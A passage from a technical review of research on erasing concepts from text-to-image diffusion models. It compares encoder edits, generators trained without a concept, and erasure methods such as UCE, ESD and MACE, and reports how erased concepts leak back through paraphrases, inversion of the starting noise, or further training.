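Training is also slower with large encoders. Ahn and Jung trained CLIP's text encoder in 90 seconds, but T5-XXL did not fit in their graphics cards' memory and took 160 minutes for each of two passes through the data. The results above cover only CLIP and T5, and it is unclear how well the methods would work on the language models that some recent generators use as encoders.

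Because the generator is unchanged, an edited encoder is easy both to install and to remove. Putting the original encoder back restores the original model exactly, with no training. Farashah and colleagues do not test against people who change the weights, and they name resistance to retraining as future work. Even an encoder that resisted retraining could still be replaced with the original.

If a model's weights are open, users can undo an edit to its text encoder by swapping in the original. A developer who edits a generator before release can keep the unedited version private, but can't withhold the original CLIP and T5 encoders, which other organizations published years ago. Swapping is hardly a concern when a company runs the model on its own servers, because users can't exchange its parts.

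## Evidence on whether the generator still holds the concept

Leakage depends on whether the generator can still draw the target. "Steed" may lie close to "horse" in the text encoder, but a generator trained without images of horses would be unlikely to draw a horse from that embedding. Comparing this generator with an ordinary one that uses the same text encoder shows how much leakage depends on what the generator has learned.

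### Generators that never saw the concept

In *Pristine Models*, Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained generators from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained one generator on all the classes and another on only 131 of them, nearly all dogs, wolves, foxes and similar animals. Both had the same design as Stable Diffusion 1.5's generator.

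Both also used Stable Diffusion 1.5's pretrained CLIP text encoder, which stayed frozen. CLIP had already learned from the web at large, and Rajan and colleagues did not remove the 869 classes from it. The encoder therefore still placed a description of a ladybug near the word "ladybug", even though the generator lacked the concept.

The test used 15 descriptions of each class without its name, such as "a small, glossy red insect with black spots". The prompts specified a plain background so that a classifier couldn't identify the object from its surroundings. The generator trained on everything drew the right class for 32.30% of the descriptions, and the generator trained without the 869 classes did so for 2.80%. When the prompt included the class name, the rates were 67% and 2%.

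The prompts and the encoder were identical, so the 91% drop on descriptions comes from the generator's training images. An embedding close to that of a concept's name is not enough for the generator to produce the concept.

Rajan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer generator design and a frozen Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. Trained on all classes, this model drew 56% of them when prompted by name and 40% when prompted by description. Descriptions worked 72% as well as names, compared with 48% in the CLIP model. This fits the expectation that T5 gives a generator more usable information from descriptions, but the two generators also differ.

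### A part of the generator that can be detached

Rajan and colleagues' own method trains the generator on all concepts, but tries to keep the restricted ones in a separate part of it. The generator's attention layers have parallel branches, including one for restricted concepts, one for ordinary concepts, and one that is shared. A language model splits each caption between the branches. If teapots are restricted and the caption describes a bronze teapot on a wooden table, the restricted branch receives "teapot" and the shared branch receives a bronze object on a wooden table. After training, the developer removes the restricted branch.

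The table compares this generator with the two ordinary ones and with the fully trained generator after a UCE edit that erases all 869 classes. The last column gives a vision-language model's score for how well pictures of the kept classes match their full captions.

| Generator | Removed classes, by name | Removed classes, by description | Kept classes, by name | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
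| Trained on all classes | 67% | 32.30% | 82% | 0.68 |
| Trained on 131 classes | 2% | 2.80% | 80% | 0.48 |
| Restricted branch removed | 0% | 2.82% | 81% | 0.63 |
| Edited with UCE | 7% | not tested | 79% | 0.31 |

When Rajan and colleagues put the restricted branch back in place of the ordinary one, the generator drew 42% of the restricted classes by name. The encoder was the same throughout, so weights in the generator determined whether the concepts appeared. This comparison is less well controlled than the first one because the language model also splits the prompts during image generation.

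UCE left more than three times as many of the named classes in the model as training without them did, and its images matched their captions less well. But erasing 869 classes at once is an extreme case, so this result is only weak evidence about erasing a single concept such as "horse".

A further experiment, with the newer generator design, shows that a generator can retain information about restricted classes that a classifier doesn't detect. Rajan and colleagues took the fully trained generator, added the branched layers and trained it again on all the data. After they removed the restricted branch, the classifier recognized none of the restricted classes in the generator's images. They also measured recall, the share of real photographs that resemble something the generator produces. For the restricted classes, recall was 0.54 in this generator, 0.22 in one that had the branches from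 the start, and 0.05 in one that was never trained on those classes. The retrained generator therefore still produced images much closer to the restricted photographs than the other two did.

### What the remaining successes could be

The 2.80% is about 365 of some 13,000 pictures. A classifier guessing at random among 1,000 classes would get about 13 right, so random errors can't explain the rest.

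Objects from some of the missing classes probably still appeared in the training photographs. ImageNet labels each photograph only by its main subject, and Rajan and colleagues divided the photographs by that label. Tennis balls and picket fences have their own classes, but they also appear in pictures of dogs. The training captions describe the whole scene, so the generator could learn some of these objects along with their names.

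Descriptions may also have helped the generator assemble an object from familiar parts. They worked about half as well as names in the generator trained on everything, but slightly better than names in the generator trained without the classes. A name is of little use to a generator that wasn't trained on it, but "red", "glossy" and "black spots" can still guide the picture. This is weak evidence, because the descriptions' advantage over names was under two percentage points.

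Rajan and colleagues also split the classes at random and kept 150 for training. The generator trained on these drew 4% of the missing classes by name, compared with 2% in the dog experiment. The random selection included moving vans, sports cars and garbage trucks, which resemble vehicles it left out. Similar classes in the training data may therefore raise the rate.

The main limit of the dog experiment is that its generator can draw almost nothing except dogs and their relatives, so it has few parts to combine. A generator that lacked only ladybugs could still draw beetles, wings and red paint, and might produce a passable ladybug from a description. The experiments don't show how often this would happen, because there are no published results for descriptions on the random split.

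### A broader collection of pictures

Rajan and colleagues came closer to a general image model with CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned pictures from the web. They restricted 11 categories, including dogs, dinosaurs, famous landmarks and jackets. A vision-language model detected at least one of these in about 38% of the pictures, and they trained one generator only on the rest. The text encoder was again a frozen Flan-T5.

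The test had 500 prompts per category, each naming an example such as a golden retriever or the Eiffel Tower. The generator trained on everything drew the restricted category for 56.42% of prompts. The rate was 5.87% for the generator trained without pictures of that category and 13.29% for the one with a detachable branch. Leaving out the pictures cut the rate by 90%, almost the same reduction as for descriptions in ImageNet.

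The 5.87% may partly reflect mistakes in sorting the data. If the tagging model missed a hypothetical 1% of the restricted pictures, tens of thousands would have stayed in the training set. The categories are also broad, so a prompt for a leather jacket counts as a success if the picture shows any jacket, coat or suit. A generator could get close to that from pictures of other clothes. On the other hand, the judge had to reject malformed objects, so a crude but recognizable dog might not count.

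Training without the restricted pictures also made the generator worse at other things. Its score on a benchmark for following detailed prompts, which contained no restricted concepts, fell from 84.21 to 79.30. A picture of a dog also teaches a generator about grass, shadows and camera angles, so leaving it out removes those examples too.

### When Stable Diffusion changed its encoder

Stable Diffusion 2 appears to show the reverse case, in which an artist's pictures stay in the training data but the artist's name stops working in prompts. Version 2.0 came out in November 2022 with a new text encoder, and users soon found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a popular way to imitate the fantasy painter, no longer had the usual effect.

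Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, which released the model, denied that the company had removed artists. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022) quotes him as saying, "There has been no specific filtering of artists here." He attributed the change to the switch from OpenAI's CLIP to OpenCLIP, which the organization LAION had trained on its own public collection of web images. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes his explanation: "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not."

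If he was right, version 1 relied heavily on its encoder to imitate Rutkowski's style. CompVis had trained that version's generator on LAION pictures too, so its training data may have included fairly few of Rutkowski's paintings. CLIP could have made up for this by placing his name near those of similar painters and near words for their style. OpenCLIP's embedding of the name may have been less informative, and the same few paintings may not have been enough for the generator to learn to connect the name with his style.

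But the encoder was only one of several changes. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* and the company's other release notes list these:

- Stability AI trained the generator from scratch, so none of version 1's weights remained.
- The training pictures came from a new selection of LAION-5B, limited to those with a predicted aesthetic score of at least 4.5.
- A filter removed pictures that a classifier considered even slightly likely to be pornographic, with a threshold of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
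- The model could make larger pictures, up to 768 × 768 pixels.
- The version for larger pictures learned to predict a mixture of noise and image instead of the noise alone.

According to a copy of the release notes on Hugging Face, the generator has the same number of parameters as in version 1.5.

The next release suggests that the data also mattered. Two weeks later, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced a version with the same encoder that "brings back many of the old prompts" and handles art styles much better. The company had trained the generator further with a looser filter, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98 according to Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*. Stability AI also admitted that the first filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the data. Fantasy paintings often show people, so that filter may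 have removed many such paintings without targeting any artist.

The announcement doesn't mention whether Rutkowski's name worked again. The press reports also rest on Mostaque's word, and he had reasons to be careful about what he said. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, considered it reasonable to assume that the company wanted to avoid legal action. The case makes it plausible that an encoder can cut off a style, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to the encoder, or whether version 2.0 could still paint in that style from a description. A cleaner test would be to train two generators on the same pictures with different encoders.

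### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

For edited models, researchers can look for the concept without having to find the right description. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the concept's name no longer steers the generator toward the concept, but the generator can still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the generator becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input.

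They applied four kinds of probe to edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4, covering ten objects and three painting styles:

- Searches for inputs that bring the target back succeeded much more often against UCE and ESD than against the most destructive edits.
- Visual context gives the edited generator part of a picture, either with an area missing or at an early stage of denoising, and tests whether it completes the target.
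- Extra noise during generation lets the picture move away from the path that the edit favors.
- Tracing follows how the pictures change as the edit becomes stronger.

The next table shows how often a classifier recognized the target. For the unfinished pictures, the original generator did the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the edited one did the rest. The table includes two edits not described earlier. Gradient ascent trains the generator to predict noise badly in pictures of the target. The task-vector method trains a copy to draw the target more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

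| Edit | Target, by name | Target, from an unfinished picture | Target, with extra noise | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

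All seven edits look successful when the prompt names the target concept, but they differ on the other probes. UCE and both versions of ESD seem mainly to make the generator avoid the concept, while gradient ascent and STEREO come closer to destroying it. The more destructive edits also make the generator lose more unrelated concepts.

Tracing gave similar results. As gradient ascent and the task-vector method were applied more strongly, the generator tended to converge on one nearby substitute for the target. With ESD, it produced a variety of unrelated images, much as it does without a prompt.

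Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the division isn't strict. STEREO looks destructive in the table, but when the original generator did ten steps instead of five, the target appeared in 21.2% of STEREO's pictures.

In the test with unfinished pictures, the original generator has already fixed part of the layout after a few steps, so a generator that was never trained on churches might still complete one if the outline is clear enough. A generator edited with gradient ascent may fail this test because the edit damaged its ability to complete pictures in general. The test with missing areas is even harder to interpret because the classifier was given the whole picture, including the part that the researchers had supplied. It recognized the target in 62% to 69% of cases for every edit.

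Extra noise gives better evidence because the embedding is the same as in an ordinary test with the target's name, so any additional churches must come from the generator. But Lu and colleagues made several pictures for each case and kept the one that best matched the target, which raises the rate of churches even without added noise.

Avoidance would explain much of the leakage under paraphrase. If an edit only stops "horse" from steering the generator toward horses, the generator can still draw them when "a large hoofed animal with a mane" steers it there.

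### Starting noise for erased pictures

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) started with a picture of a concept that had been erased from a generator, such as a photograph of a church. They ran the generator's denoising process in reverse to find the starting noise from which it would recreate the picture. They then checked how likely the generator was to start from similar noise.

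For a starting grid $z$ with $d$ numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, the negative log-likelihood is

$$-\log p(z)=\frac d2\log(2\pi)+\frac12\lVert z\rVert^2$$

Rusanovsky and colleagues measured how far pictures of erased concepts and ordinary photographs were from random noise, with a lower value meaning more likely noise. They then compared the two groups using a ratio. A ratio of 1 means that both groups are equally far from random noise, and a high ratio would suggest successful erasure. Their example of good erasure has a ratio of 43.

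The highest ratio was 2.49 across nine erasure methods and six concepts, including churches, parachutes and garbage trucks. The edited generators also recreated the pictures accurately. For each of several test pictures, Rusanovsky and colleagues found at least ten widely separated noise grids that produced it.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the formula uses only the length of $z$. Noise of the usual length that contained a faint outline of a church would count as likely, even though random sampling would almost never produce such an outline. The results show that suitable noise exists, but not how often random noise would lead to a church.

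The method can also recreate things that no generator has learned as a concept. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and looked for noise that would make the edited generator reproduce the shuffled picture. The generator reproduced it roughly. After they put the squares of its output back in order, the picture's CLIP similarity to "church" was only 10% lower than the original's.

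Rusanovsky and colleagues point out that the noise for the shuffled picture was less likely than the noise for the original, and the copy less accurate. The formula supports the first point. Stable Diffusion 1.4 starts from 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, so random noise has an average negative log-likelihood of about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The original church scored 23,050, about two standard deviations below the average, and the shuffled one scored 23,890, about seven above. The method therefore distinguishes natural pictures from scrambled ones. To show that it also detects a remembered church, someone would have to run it on a generator trained without pictures of churches, and the study did not include that control.

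### Concepts that return after unrelated training

Stronger evidence comes from training an edited generator further on pictures that don't show the target. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased automobiles, ships and birds together from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then trained the model on randomly chosen pictures of other objects and prompted it again for the erased ones, by name and by synonym. They used CLIP to classify whether the generated pictures showed them.

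| Edit | Erased objects drawn before further training | Erased objects drawn after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SDD | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| MACE | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 3.0% |

EraseDiff erased the concepts almost completely, but the model recovered almost all of them after training on the new pictures. It could not have learned what ships and birds look like from those pictures, so most of that information must have survived the edit. The ImageNet experiment supports this inference, because a generator that had never been trained on a class almost never produced it, even after full training on pictures of other things.

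UCE and MACE resisted recovery in this test. In another test, with 100 erased celebrities, further training on pictures of other celebrities raised recognition of the erased ones from 4.2% to 39.1% in models edited with MACE, but only from 0.1% to 0.4% in models edited with UCE. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is more stable because its formula maps the target directly to a more general concept.

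Although UCE's edit is stable, the generator may still hold the concept. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the target was easier to recover from an unfinished picture after UCE than after any other edit. The likely explanation is that unrelated training does little to undo UCE's change to the name, while the generator's ability to draw the object remains in weights that UCE did not change. An edit can therefore survive further training and still allow a description of the object to produce it.

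Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, based on a generator that predicts noise with a single matrix $W$. Suppose that erasure has removed everything in a set of directions $C$, so that $P_CW=0$, where $P_C$ projects onto those directions. At a noise level $\alpha_t$, the training gradient in these directions is

$$P_C\nabla_W L=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;P_C$$

This gradient is not zero, so further training changes $W$ in the erased directions. The paper concludes that some recovery is inevitable if the new training data overlap with those directions at all. But the gradient would be the same for a generator that had never learned the concept, because it only reflects the need to predict noise in every direction. The theory explains why training disturbs an erasure but not why ships come back instead of something else, so the experiment is better evidence that the generator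 kept the concept.

### Dividing the leakage between encoder and generator

Leakage needs both the text encoder and the generator, so changing either one alone can block most of the unwanted pictures. Training the generator without the relevant pictures removed about 90% of successes in Rajan and colleagues' experiments. TEA's edit of the text encoder removed about 99% of explicit content in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The encoder's and the generator's shares of the leakage therefore don't add up to 100%.

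Whether the generator still holds the concept is clearer when either the encoder or the generator is kept fixed. With the encoder fixed, the generator's training accounted for the difference between 32.30% and 2.80% for descriptions in ImageNet. In the EMMA tests, MACE nearly eliminated the target when the prompt named it, but long descriptions often still produced it. The same edited weights handled both kinds of prompt, so the gap arose because the encoder gave the descriptions embeddings that the edit did not cover.

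After edits with ESD, UCE or MACE, descriptions in the EMMA tests still produced the target at 31% to 50% of the original rate. In the ImageNet experiment, a generator that had never seen the target produced it at about 9% of the rate of one that had. If the same 9% applied to the EMMA objects, roughly 72% to 83% of the leakage after those edits would depend on what the generator had learned about the target and kept. The rest would come from similar objects, familiar parts and errors by the judge.

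The true share is probably lower for a general image model, which can assemble more objects from familiar parts than a generator trained mostly on dogs. It should also vary with the target. A generator trained on donkeys and zebras but not horses could get fairly close to a horse from a description, but a particular company's logo would be much harder to produce without having been trained on it.
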